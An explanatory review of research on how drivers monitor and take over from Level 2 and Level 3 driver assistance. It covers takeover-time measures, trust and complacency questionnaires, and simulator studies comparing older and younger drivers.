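# Individual differences in how drivers supervise and take over from driver assistance

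## What driver assistance asks of drivers and how drivers can differ

Driver assistance is equipment that does part of the driving while a person stays responsible for the rest. The simplest kinds hold a set speed or warn of a car in the blind spot. More capable kinds steer and control speed together, so the driver has to watch a system that usually works and take over when it doesn't. People differ in how well they do this and in how willing they are to do it at all. Researchers study those differences with questionnaires, driving simulators, cameras in private cars and crash investigation files. Their recurring questions are how much of the outcome depends on the driver rather than the situation, and whether safeguards that protect the average driver also protect the least attentive one.

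### Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, everywhere). PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, reprints the engineering association's chart, which includes what the human has to do at each level. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls speed at the same time, but the person behind the wheel is still driving and must supervise constantly. At Level 3, conditional automation, that person is not driving while the feature is on, but must drive when the feature requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to take over.

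BMW has sold both a Level 2 and a Level 3 system, which BMWBLOG's *BMW 7 Series Facelift Losing Level 3 Autonomous Driving Tech* (2026) describes. The Level 2 system, on sale in the iX3, allows hands-free driving on approved motorways at up to 130 km/h and changes lane once the driver confirms by looking in the mirror. The driver must keep watching the road. An onboard camera checks this, and the car will not move if the camera detects inattention, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). The Level 3 system, an option on the 7 Series from 2024, worked only up to 60 km/h. Within that limit, the driver could look away from the traffic and stream a film, and legal responsibility passed from the driver to the car, according to auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*. The Level 2 system costs about a quarter as much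 as the Level 3 system but requires far more of the driver's attention.

BMW dropped the Level 3 option in 2026 because too few people bought it. Mercedes-Benz did much the same with Drive Pilot, which Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, calls the only Level 3 product that American drivers could get. The current examples are mostly Chinese. In December 2025 the Chinese government approved two Level 3 models for public roads, including the Arcfox Alpha S, which drives itself at up to 80 km/h on designated motorways and expressways in Beijing. People's Daily Online's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* says its driver may not close their eyes for long, unfasten the seat belt or leave the seat. When the pilot began, ordinary buyers could not drive the car themselves. Xinhua's *Volkswagen begins Level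 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026) reports that Volkswagen is testing a Level 3 system in Hefei and wants it ready by 2027.

Level 2, by contrast, is common. More than half of the new models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered it, according to IIHS, a road-safety institute that American insurers fund.

Research on takeovers, in which drivers return to manual control, tends to focus on conditional automation (Level 3). Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, searched two databases for work on takeovers. Their search terms named no level of automation, yet they could treat the 100 articles they kept as a literature on conditional automation. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, report that most studies use simulators. The typical participant is therefore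 in a simulator and hears an alert, whereas the typical driver who has to take over on a real road is in a Level 2 car, which may give no alert.

A system can only warn of a problem it has detected. In Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, a reviewer was testing a Level 2 system on a Californian motorway when the car failed to detect another vehicle coming up fast in the left lane. It began to move into that vehicle's path, and the reviewer grabbed the wheel. The same car also gave several alerts to put hands on the wheel when little was going on, so Level 2 cars do give alerts, but not reliably when they matter. Regular users learn to expect this. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Level 2 systems, who commonly said they switched the system off because they saw a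 failure coming.

Even at Level 3, the driver may have to take over without any request after a mechanical fault in the vehicle, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*, which describes such cases as rare.

### One takeover, step by step

A driver at Level 3 might be watching a film at 120 km/h when the car's sensors detect a blocked lane seven seconds, or 233 metres, ahead.

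1. An alert sounds, and the driver notices it. This alert is the takeover request.
2. The driver looks up from the screen.
3. The driver works out the scene: which lane is blocked, what is in the mirrors, how fast everyone is going.
4. The driver decides whether to brake or change lane.
5. The driver brakes or steers.

Wu and colleagues group these steps into four phases (perception, cognition, decision-making and response). In practice the steps overlap, so a driver can have both hands on the wheel before knowing what is wrong.

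That overlap makes *takeover time* harder to define. Liang and colleagues measure it from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input, which they identify by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. Other researchers measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues reject that definition because earlier experiments found that the time to get physically ready hardly changes from one scenario to the next, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which definition each one used.

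An earlier meta-analysis that Liang and colleagues cite pooled 520 takeover cases and found a short mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the example above, the car would travel about 90 of the 233 metres in 2.72 seconds. But takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most drivers take over quickly while a minority take much longer, and a system designed around the mean would give that minority too little time.

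The seven seconds in the example are the *time budget*, the time between the request and when the car reaches the obstacle or the system reaches its limit. Experimenters often use seven seconds for distracted drivers, though studies recommend budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Drive Pilot allowed up to ten seconds before the car made an emergency stop, according to Green Car Congress' *Mercedes-Benz begins sales of DRIVE PILOT Level 3 conditionally automated driving* (2022).

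Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers who had five seconds to take over did so in 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers who had seven seconds took 2.89. A fast takeover may therefore show only that the driver had little time, so researchers also measure *takeover quality*, which is how safe and stable the driving is afterwards. They count collisions, record how hard the driver braked and how far the car strayed in its lane, and compute the minimum time to collision (the fewest seconds that separated the car from a crash, assuming nobody changed speed or course). Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in use and no agreed standard among them. The indicators can also conflict. Some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as the mark of a good takeover, but others object that drivers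 often achieve it by braking abruptly, which counts against them on measures of braking.

At Level 2, only the start of the sequence differs. Time is measured from the critical event, because there may be no takeover request. Step 1 depends entirely on where the driver is looking, so a driver who is reading a message may never begin the sequence.

At Level 2, the driver's behaviour before an event matters as much as the response to it. Researchers measure how drivers monitor the road in three main ways: the frequency and length of off-road glances, whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and non-driving tasks such as texting or watching video. All three measure attention only indirectly. Nordhoff cites reports of Tesla drivers who manipulated the steering wheel to feign attentiveness, and a driver can stare straight ahead while thinking about something else.

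### Being able to respond and choosing to watch

Two drivers can fail in the same way for different reasons. One was watching the road and saw another car, but was too slow to work out what to do. This driver lacked ability, and an earlier warning helps. The other could have responded quickly enough but was looking at a phone. This driver lacked motivation, and needs something that brings their eyes back to the road before anything has gone wrong.

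Different traits should matter for drivers' ability and for their motivation. For ability, researchers look at age, driving experience, working memory (holding and manipulating information over a few seconds) and the wider set of executive functions, the mental abilities that control attention and action. For motivation, they look at attitudes and personality, mostly with questionnaires. They measure trust propensity (a stable tendency to trust machines before knowing a particular one), complacency potential (the tendency to monitor automation less than its reliability warrants), technology affinity (the tendency to seek out and explore technical systems) and sensation seeking (the wish for novel and intense experience and a readiness to take risks for it).

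This division is not clear-cut. Age could affect both sides if older drivers respond more slowly but also watch more carefully. A novice may read traffic poorly and, partly for that reason, rely on the system more. Reviews of takeover research don't always make the distinction either. Liang and colleagues build on a model by the psychologist Ray Fuller, in which drivers adjust their behaviour to what they think the task demands and what they think they can manage. They sort the influences on takeover time into task demand and driver capability, and place trust in automation under capability. This does little harm for Level 3, but it hides the most important distinction for Level 2, where a very trusting driver may be capable of taking over but not be watching the road.

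The same distinction limits what Level 3 experiments can show about drivers of Level 2 cars. In a typical Level 3 experiment, the researcher picks the non-driving task. The list that Wu and colleagues compile includes reading a magazine, counting change, playing Tetris and a memory test in which participants compare each item with the one two places back. Cautious people look away because the task requires it, and careless people look back because they get an alert. On a real road, these people would differ in when they chose to look away and when they chose to look back, but the experiment removes both choices. The remaining differences are mostly in ability. A finding that some group takes over half a second later at Level 3 is therefore decent evidence about how fast that group responds, but very weak evidence about who would have been watching the road in a Level 2 car.

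### Differences between drivers and within one driver

Drivers differ from one another, and each driver also differs from one occasion to the next. The table below gives takeover times in seconds for four drivers in three situations. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Driver | Empty road | Dense traffic | Dense traffic while texting | Driver's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
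| Bo | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Cem | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Dora | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| *Situation's average* | *2.0* | *3.0* | *4.0* | *3.0* |

The last column shows how drivers differ from each other. Dora is on average 1.2 seconds slower than Ana. Each row shows how much one driver varies, and this variation is larger. Ana is steadier than everyone except Cem, but even she is 1.4 seconds slower at her worst than at her best.

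Statisticians put a number on this with the variance, the average squared distance from the overall mean (3.0 seconds here). The variance splits into parts. In this table the drivers' averages account for 20% of it and the situations for 67%. The remaining 13% is what neither explains, such as the fact that Bo is the quickest of the four on an empty road and only third when texting. That could be a lasting feature of Bo or one bad moment, and with a single try in each situation nobody can tell which. (The 20% contains a little luck too, since each average rests on only three tries.)

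Real experiments have the same limit whenever each participant faces a given situation only once. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Within each condition, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, roughly a typical distance from the mean) was about one second. That spread combines lasting differences between drivers with chance variation from one takeover to the next, and only repeated measurements of the same drivers can separate the two. The pooled studies bear on how large the lasting part is in real data.

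Most findings about traits are reported as a correlation, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures follow a straight line. A value of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means that one measure predicts the other exactly. The square of *r* is the share of variance in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3, respectable by the standards of personality research, accounts for 9% of the variance.

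Suppose a trait correlates at 0.3 with takeover time, and takeover times have a standard deviation of one second. Knowing a driver's trait score reduces the typical prediction error only from 1.00 to 0.95 seconds, too little to help pick out dangerous individuals. But drivers who score one standard deviation higher on the trait take over 0.3 seconds later on average. A car at 120 km/h travels 10 metres in that time, which could matter over a whole population of drivers. The correlation alone does not show that the trait causes the delay.

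A trait's correlation also depends on whether researchers compare it with each driver's average or with the separate times. A driver's trait score stays the same whether the road is empty or full, so it can account only for differences between drivers. In the invented table, those differences make up 20% of the variance in the twelve separate times, so even a trait that matched the four drivers' averages perfectly would correlate at only 0.45 with those times (0.45 squared is about 0.20). For the same drivers, a trait that correlated at 0.3 with the twelve times would correlate at 0.67 with the four averages.

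## Questionnaires for trust, complacency, technology affinity and sensation seeking

Researchers mostly measure drivers' attitudes and personality with questionnaires. Drivers usually rate statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher averages the ratings to get a score for each trait.

Most of these questionnaires are based on the theory that people who trust a system check it less often and attend to something else, so they notice late or not at all when it fails. If some people trust machines more readily than others, or see less point in checking them, they should supervise driver assistance less well, and a questionnaire might identify them beforehand.

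### Three layers of trust

In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies in which people worked with an automated system towards a goal. They divided the variation in trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is another name for trust propensity. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, such as how busy the person is and how much is at risk. *Learned trust* comes from experience with the system.

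Trust propensity, a driver's general disposition to trust, should matter most when a Level 2 car is new, because the driver has little else to go on. After a month of uneventful commuting, trust rests largely on that experience, though it may still drop on a wet night. In their review, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) write that the trait stays stable but its effect fades as the person gets to know the system. Learned trust can change within a single trip, as Kraus and colleagues (2019) found in *The More You Know*, where trust measured repeatedly during a simulated automated drive increased. *Trust in automated vehicles*, by Walker, Forster and colleagues, also gives experience a vital role in calibration, the process of matching trust to what a system can do.

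Propensity to trust matters most when a driver first meets a system, so a correlation found among first-time users in a laboratory probably overstates its importance for long-standing owners. But experience can correct a disposition only if the driver uses the system and pays attention to how it performs. A distrustful buyer may leave the system off and learn nothing about it, while a trusting one who rarely looks up may miss the small errors that would have lowered their trust.

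### The complacency scales

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale in 1993. They collected 100 statements about automation, and four readers cut these to 16, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019). For one item, respondents rate whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a bank clerk. Other items mention video recorders and library card catalogues.

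The original sample had 139 people. A factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, produced four subscales: confidence, reliance, trust and safety. Their reliability looked good, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.82 and 0.95. (Alpha measures how consistently people answer the items of one scale. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly want at least 0.7.)

Merritt and colleagues could not reproduce this. In their sample of 475, alpha was 0.71 for confidence but only 0.34 to 0.39 for the other three subscales. Neither a four-part structure nor a single overall score fitted the answers well, though many researchers still add all the items into one score. Merritt and colleagues had only the 12 of 16 items listed in the 1993 paper, and the missing items may partly explain these results.

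The larger problem is that the items are mostly about whether automation is reliable and useful, whereas researchers now define complacency as watching automation too little. Someone can believe that autopilots make flying safer and still watch one closely.

Merritt and colleagues therefore wrote ten new items that name no particular technology. Many describe a busy moment, because earlier experiments had found complacency when people had another task to do at the same time, but not when monitoring was their only job. The researchers validated the items in a single online study. They paid 500 people 50 cents each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and dropped 25 for careless or extreme answers. They looked for groups of items in one random half of the sample and confirmed them in the other.

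The items formed two subscales. *Alleviating Workload* covers attitudes to handing tasks over, for example whether automation should make people's work easier. *Monitoring* covers attitudes to checking automation, for example whether constant checking wastes time. The subscales correlate at only 0.14, so keenness to use automation is only weakly related to willingness to monitor it. On average, respondents agreed that they should pay attention to an automated aid (4.0 out of 5), but they were much closer to neutral on whether they would watch it carefully when they had a lot to do (3.3).

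For the outcome measure, respondents imagined being very busy in five situations, including a ride in a self-driving car, and rated how often they would check the automation, from never to constantly. The table gives the results for the study's main scales. "High expectations" is a separate scale for the belief that automation performs almost perfectly.

| Scale | Alpha | Correlation with propensity to trust machines | Correlation with intended monitoring |
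|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 complacency scale (12 items) | 0.74 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| Alleviating Workload | 0.84 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Monitoring | 0.77 | 0.16 | −0.38 |
| High expectations | 0.69 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Propensity to trust machines | 0.89 | – | −0.15 |

Going by the item scoring, a high Monitoring score means that a person sees *less* need to watch, though the paper's text is inconsistent on this. The abstract gives the correlation with intended monitoring as −0.42, but the tables show that this figure is a regression weight. The Monitoring subscale accounts for 14% of the variance in intended monitoring and trust propensity for about 2%, while the 1993 scale has almost no relation to it.

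That 14% is less impressive than it looks, because people answered nearly the same question twice in one sitting. Those who said they wouldn't watch automation carefully when busy also said they wouldn't watch a self-driving car much when busy. Merritt and colleagues accept that people may not behave as they say they would, and recommend eye tracking as a stronger test.

### Trust propensity and technology affinity

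Merritt introduced the table's six-item trust scale in 2011. A typical item is about trusting machines until they give reason for doubt.

Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024) built a newer scale more systematically in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*. They collected 609 items from 52 existing trust scales and discarded many that did not measure trust. Four experts rated the remaining items, and a few new ones were written to fill gaps. The final scale has 14 items, with a six-item short form, and covers four facets: the respondent's belief in the competence, benevolence and integrity of automated technology, and their tendency to trust by default.

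Respondents judged about 35% of the scale's items on benevolence and integrity unanswerable for technology, but their answers to these items followed much the same pattern as their answers to the rest. In the main sample of 669 British adults, the four facets were so closely correlated that the researchers advise against interpreting them separately. The scale's internal consistency was very good, and its scores were fairly stable over a year, about as much as those for agreeableness, one of the standard broad personality traits.

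For validation, participants watched two videos of robots, each under a minute long, and rated how trustworthy the robots seemed and whether they would use them. Propensity to trust technology predicted both ratings better than propensity to trust people did. Participants also imagined a game in which they could send a robot any part of £10. The amount sent would triple, and the robot could then return some of it. The two propensities predicted the amount sent about equally well. This game was the closest the study came to measuring behaviour, and none of the tests involved driving. Scholz and colleagues note that evidence linking self-reported trust propensity to behaviour is scarce.

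For technology affinity they used the nine-item Affinity for Technology Interaction scale (Franke, Attig and Wessel, 2019). It is based on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and a typical item asks whether the person likes to explore technical systems in detail. The scale has no subscales. Its developers tested it on more than 1,500 people and reported good to excellent reliability. High scorers also said they had more success at solving technical problems, so this evidence is self-reported too.

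Scholz and colleagues found that people with high technology affinity tend to trust automated technology more. The two scales are not interchangeable, however, because trust propensity explained an extra 1% to 8% of the variance in the study's outcomes after affinity was taken into account. It is harder to say how affinity affects supervision. A driver who likes exploring systems may learn where the assistance fails and watch more closely there, or may enjoy testing its limits on public roads.

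### Sensation seeking and its record in ordinary driving

Sensation seeking has a longer history in road safety than the other traits. The best-known instrument is the Sensation Seeking Scale, which the psychologist Marvin Zuckerman began developing in the 1960s. In its widely used fifth form, respondents choose between two statements in each of 40 items, such as wanting to try parachuting or never wanting to. This form has four subscales: thrill and adventure seeking, experience seeking, disinhibition and boredom susceptibility. The total score is reasonably reliable, with an alpha above 0.8, but the boredom susceptibility subscale is usually less reliable. This is a drawback because boredom susceptibility is probably the most relevant of the four for drivers supervising an assistance system.

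In *Personal Factors*, Goldenbeld and van Schagen found fairly consistently that manual drivers who score high on sensation seeking report more speeding, risky overtaking, drink-driving and crashes. In various studies, the link remains after researchers control for demographics and other traits. However, the trait's independent effect is generally small, and it may be smaller than it appears because most of the evidence comes from self-report surveys. In *Designing for Personality in Autonomous Vehicles*, Völkel, Schödel and Hussmann (2018) call the relationship with aggressive driving and traffic violations strong, though they describe findings on personality and driving in general as mixed. Goldenbeld and van Schagen's assessment is safer to rely on because it separates the trait's effect from the effects of factors that tend to accompany it.

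This record may not carry over to assisted driving. A sensation seeker might get bored and pick up a phone. But Völkel and colleagues point out that some drivers find assistance takes the fun out of driving. A sensation seeker who feels that way may switch it off.

### From broad personality to trust in a car

Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *What's Driving Me?*, tried to put several of these traits into one model. They adapted a hierarchical theory of personality by John Mowen, in which broad traits influence narrower ones and the narrow ones are closest to what a person does. The model has three levels:

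- **Elemental:** extraversion, neuroticism (a tendency to experience negative emotions) and self-esteem.
- **Situational:** technology affinity and the general tendency to trust other people. "Situational" here means a trait that applies to a class of situations, and has nothing to do with Hoff and Bashir's situational trust.
- **Surface:** trust propensity towards automation, and how acceptable the person found automated driving beforehand.

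The model predicts learned trust in an automated driving system. It explained a large proportion of the variance in trust in the study used to refine it and again in a replication with an independent sample.

A model in which broad traits act through narrower ones helps explain why broad traits often correlate weakly with trust in a machine. If extraversion affects trust only through a chain of narrower traits, its total effect is the product of the effects at each link. With three links at a hypothetical 0.4 each, the total is about 0.06. A study with an ordinary sample size could easily miss an effect that small, or detect it and then fail to replicate it.

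Findings on broad traits are mixed. Li, Yao and colleagues (2020) single out openness in *Personality Openness Predicts Driver Trust in Automated Driving*, but openness is not among the traits that Kraus and colleagues' results support. Scholz and colleagues found that trust propensity was related to extraversion but not to emotionality, which includes fear and anxiety and so overlaps with neuroticism. The studies used different questionnaires and outcomes, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but no broad trait has proved to be a dependable predictor.

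The large proportion of explained variance also needs careful interpretation, because one of the surface-level predictors is whether people already found automated driving acceptable. That opinion ought to predict trust in an automated car, so it is a stretch to attribute all of the explained variance to personality. The model's final outcome is trust, so it does not show whether the more trusting drivers looked at the road less.

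### Overlap between the scales and the case for averages

Several of these instruments measure partly the same thing. The 1993 complacency scale correlates at 0.54 with propensity to trust machines, and measurement error lowers that figure. The standard correction, dividing by the square root of the product of the two scales' alphas, gives about 0.67. If complacency potential predicts a behaviour in one study and trust propensity predicts it in another, both results may well reflect the same effect.

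Scales with the same name can also measure different things. The 1993 scale and the Monitoring subscale are both called measures of complacency potential, but they correlate at 0.05. A study's conclusion about "complacency potential" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers used. Kohn and colleagues find a similar problem across the trust literature, where researchers often write their own scales without validating them or measure a different part of trust from the one they intended.

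The validation studies for the revised complacency scale and the newer trust scale compare them with other questionnaires or with imagined choices, not with actual monitoring. The older complacency scale has a near-zero correlation with intended monitoring, but Merritt and colleagues report that many earlier studies linked it to task performance or error detection, so its record is somewhat better than that correlation suggests. Experiments that record where drivers look are a harder test of all these scales.

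Defenders of trait questionnaires have a good reply to complaints about small correlations. A scale need only predict a driver's average, with which a trait correlates more strongly than with any single glance. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.15 with whether a driver is watching the road at a random moment, and lasting differences between drivers make up 10% of the variance in such moments. If the rest is unrelated from one moment to the next, the correlation with an average over *k* moments is

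0.15 × √(*k* / (1 + 0.1(*k* − 1))).

The value is 0.34 for 10 moments and 0.45 for 100. Crash risk builds up over thousands of trips, so the average is arguably the right thing to predict.

This defence explains small correlations with single acts, such as one takeover in a simulator, but it explains the results in the table above much less well. Someone who reports how often they would check a self-driving car is already summarising many moments, and Merritt and colleagues averaged the answers over five situations. The defence also depends on the tendency being general. According to Merritt and colleagues, nobody has yet tested whether complacency potential extends across different technologies, and a person might watch a car closely and a navigation app hardly at all.

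Merritt and colleagues also discuss *situation strength*, meaning how clearly a situation dictates what people should do. Strong situations tend to make people behave alike. A participant with an experimenter close by and instructions to watch the road is in a strong situation, so a scale that doesn't predict behavior there might still predict who looks away on their fiftieth commute. The car can also create a strong situation. If an alert sounds whenever the driver looks away for a few seconds, trusting and wary drivers may watch the road about equally.

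## Simulator experiments on older drivers' takeovers

A literature review covered 14 publications on older drivers' takeovers, all of them simulator studies of Level 3 automation. Five reported poorer takeover performance among older drivers. Most found that older drivers were slower to take over, but the findings on takeover quality conflicted. Both counts can be right if the slower drivers often took over as safely as younger ones.

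### Watching the road or reading aloud

*Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment at Newcastle University that compared 39 drivers aged 60 to 81 (mean 71) with 37 aged 20 to 35 (mean 26). The simulated car drove itself for one minute on an otherwise empty road, at 30 mph in a city for some participants and at 60 mph on a motorway for the others. Then a stationary car blocked the lane, and a written and spoken request gave the driver 20 seconds to take over, far more than the usual seven.

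Each participant took over once after watching the road and once after reading aloud from a tablet 45 degrees to the left of the steering wheel. Reading aloud let the experimenters check that the driver was occupied. The table gives average times in seconds, all measured from the takeover request except the last.

| Measure | Older, watching | Older, reading | Younger, watching | Younger, reading |
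|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, hands and feet in driving position | 1.37 | 2.92 | 1.30 | 2.12 |
| Takeover time | 2.35 | 4.47 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Indicator on for the lane change | 6.56 | 10.09 | 6.58 | 7.41 |
| Minimum time to collision | 11.96 | 8.68 | 10.53 | 10.14 |

After watching the road, the older drivers took over no later than the younger ones. Reading added 2.1 seconds to the older drivers' takeover time, but only half a second to the younger drivers'. So the older drivers' delay came from switching back from another task, not from responding to the request itself.

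Li and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variance a factor accounts for after removing the effects of the other factors. For takeover time, it was 0.112 for age and 0.465 for reading versus watching. The 11% is a share of the differences between drivers, while the 47% is a share of the variation within drivers, since every driver both read and watched. Road type is a fairer comparison for age because it also differed between drivers. Its effect size was 0.118, so being on a motorway rather than a city road mattered about as much as being 71 rather than 26. Nearly nine-tenths of the variation in drivers' average takeover times that remained after accounting for road type was unrelated to age group.

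Nobody crashed, and only one takeover, by an older driver who had been reading, was critical, which Li and colleagues define as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. Overall, the two age groups had almost the same time to collision. Reading reduced it more for the older drivers, but this difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048, effect size 0.053). Li and colleagues conclude that 20 seconds was enough for both groups and that older drivers made up for being slower by using more of that time.

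However, the older drivers drove less smoothly. Their steering angle varied more (a standard deviation of 8.5 degrees against 5.2, effect size 0.175), and their peak acceleration, which combines braking, speeding up and swerving, was higher (2.95 against 2.26 m/s², effect size 0.070). Neither difference depended reliably on what the driver had been doing before the takeover. The differences may therefore reflect how older volunteers handle this simulator in general, but the experiment had no fully manual drive to test this.

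The younger participants also tended to drive less. Fifteen of the 37, many of them students, drove less than 3,000 miles a year, compared with six of the 39 older participants. If regular driving helps with takeovers, the experiment understates the effect of ageing alone.

### Rain, snow and fog

Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles*, used the same scenario in four kinds of weather, and all participants read aloud before the takeover request. The number of participants, their ages and their mileages are identical to those in the first experiment. The clear-weather averages match the reading averages above to within about a hundredth of a second, which suggests that both papers use the same drives.

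This paper also reports that takeover times in clear weather had a standard deviation of 1.61 seconds for older drivers and 0.89 seconds for younger drivers. The two groups' averages are therefore about one standard deviation apart, a large difference by the usual conventions. If the times followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen older driver would still take over faster than a randomly chosen younger one about one time in four. A driver one standard deviation slower than their age group's average takes 6.1 seconds if older and 4.0 seconds if younger.

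| Weather | Visibility | Takeover time, older | Takeover time, younger | Collisions and critical encounters, older | Collisions and critical encounters, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 m | 4.46 s | 3.09 s | 1 (with rain) | 1 (with rain) |
| Rain | 400 m | 4.32 s | 3.34 s | – | – |
| Snow | 200 m | 4.16 s | 3.76 s | 17 | 6 |
| Fog | 100 m | 4.36 s | 4.24 s | 26 | 24 |

As the weather got worse, younger drivers took longer to take over but older drivers did not, so the gap in takeover time nearly closed. This pattern was borderline (p = 0.050). Older drivers had 44 collisions or critical encounters in total, compared with 31 for younger drivers. In snow, older drivers had almost three times as many of these events, even though the age gap in takeover time was only 0.4 seconds. Comparing takeover times alone would therefore have made the age groups look more alike in bad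 weather than they were.

The fog was hard for everybody because drivers could see only about 100 metres, while the takeover request on the motorway came 536 metres before the obstacle. Anyone who stayed at 60 mph would have driven for 16 seconds without seeing the obstacle and then had less than four seconds to react. The request also gave no reason for the takeover. Li (2019) later compared three interfaces in *Investigating Older Drivers' Takeover Performance and Requirements*, the doctoral thesis behind these papers, and found that drivers benefited most from the one that gave the vehicle's status and the reason for the takeover.

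Snow separated the age groups more than fog did, and the reason is less obvious. Across all weather conditions, time to collision averaged 5.1 seconds for older drivers and 6.9 for younger drivers (effect size 0.080, compared with 0.400 for weather), and the size of this gap did not depend reliably on the weather. A constant gap can still produce very different numbers of critical encounters, because an encounter counts as critical only below 1.5 seconds. In clear weather, most drivers in both groups were far above that limit. In fog, where the overall average was 2.8 seconds, many in both groups fell below it. Snow was in between, with an average of 4.5 seconds, and a difference of a couple of seconds there could put a driver above or below the limit.

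Li and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that older people keep their already slow responses from slowing further and lose accuracy as a result. The two explanations are compatible. The simulator did not model slippery roads, and the car drove as fast in fog as in sunshine, so the number of crashes is a poor guide to how often a real system would put drivers in this position.

### Drivers in their sixties and drivers over seventy

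The "older" drivers in these experiments span more than two decades in age. In *Should older people be considered a homogeneous group*, Li, Blythe and colleagues (2021) compared 15 people aged 60 to 69 with 24 aged 70 and over. The 70-and-over group took over more slowly, and their takeovers were less stable and more critical, although they were more positive about Level 3 automation.

These are almost certainly the same 39 people as in the two earlier papers. Combining the two subgroups gives a mean age of 71.18 and a standard deviation of 6.06, exactly the figures those papers give for their older group. The finding is still useful, because an average for the over-sixties hides it. But anyone counting papers for and against an age effect should treat the three Newcastle papers as one sample.

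### Experiments with no age gap in takeover time

Körber and colleagues (2016), by contrast, found that age had no significant effect on takeover time among drivers who answered questions over a hands-free phone while the car drove itself. But the older drivers braked more often and harder, kept a longer time to collision, and had fewer collisions and critical encounters. Körber and colleagues attributed this caution to the older drivers' greater driving experience.

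In the Newcastle experiments hard braking counted against older drivers, but in Körber's it looks like caution. The time to collision helps to distinguish caution from a late response. A driver who brakes hard and keeps a long distance from the obstacle has probably decided early to slow down, which fits Körber's older drivers. One who brakes hard and still ends up close to the obstacle is more likely to be correcting a late start, which fits the Newcastle drivers in bad weather.

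Li and colleagues list three more experiments that found no significant effect of age on takeover time:

- Miller and colleagues (2016) had people watch a film, read a story from a tablet or monitor the car. Neither age nor the activity made a significant difference to takeover performance.
- Molnar (2017) gave people no other task and allowed them to choose when to switch the automation on. Drivers aged 65 to 75 behaved much like those aged 25 to 45.
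- Clark and Feng (2017) allowed people to do whatever they liked while the car drove, and gave them either 4.5 or 7.5 seconds' notice.

Clark's 2016 master's thesis, *Limited Self-Driving Vehicle Automation*, compared 17 younger participants (mean age 20) with 18 older ones (mean age 70). In video recordings, the younger participants mostly used electronic devices, while the older ones tended to talk. These activities did not generally impair the takeover, although there was a trend for older drivers who were more absorbed in them to brake harder. The older drivers also benefited more from longer notice, responding faster when they had 7.5 seconds than when they had 4.5. This is unusual, because drivers generally take over more slowly when they have more time.

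A non-significant result from groups this small is weak evidence that age makes no difference. With 17 or 18 people per group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation. The Newcastle gap was that large, but only after a task designed to take people's eyes and minds completely off the road. An experiment of Clark's size would probably miss a gap half as big.

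### A longer drive at Level 2

All of these experiments tested Level 3 automation, and the Newcastle car drove itself for only a minute. *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024) describes a partial-automation experiment closer to what owners do today. It compared 42 older drivers (mean age 65.5) with 40 younger ones (mean age 37.2). Hazards came up in the eighth and thirty-ninth minutes. Some participants had to monitor the road, while others could choose to do non-driving tasks.

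The older drivers supervised more conscientiously than the younger ones in several respects. They were less drowsy, judging by their own ratings and the share of time their eyes were shut. They also spent less time looking at non-driving tasks and used adaptive cruise control for less of the drive. Yet they took over more slowly, with higher peak acceleration and less steady lane-keeping.

The eye-tracking results suggest one reason. Older drivers looked at each point for longer and moved their eyes shorter distances between points, so they explored the scene less, even though they spent more of the time looking at it. The older group was more willing to watch but less able to respond. Non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, with more collisions and longer takeover times, so the older drivers' reluctance to do them was sensible.

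### Why the results disagree

Li and colleagues suggest that their experiment found an age gap in takeover time because it had more older participants, with a higher average age, than earlier studies. The comparison of people in their sixties with those over 70 makes this plausible. But Clark's older group was only a year younger on average than Li's, and the 2024 experiment found a gap with participants six years younger, so average age alone can't explain much of the disagreement.

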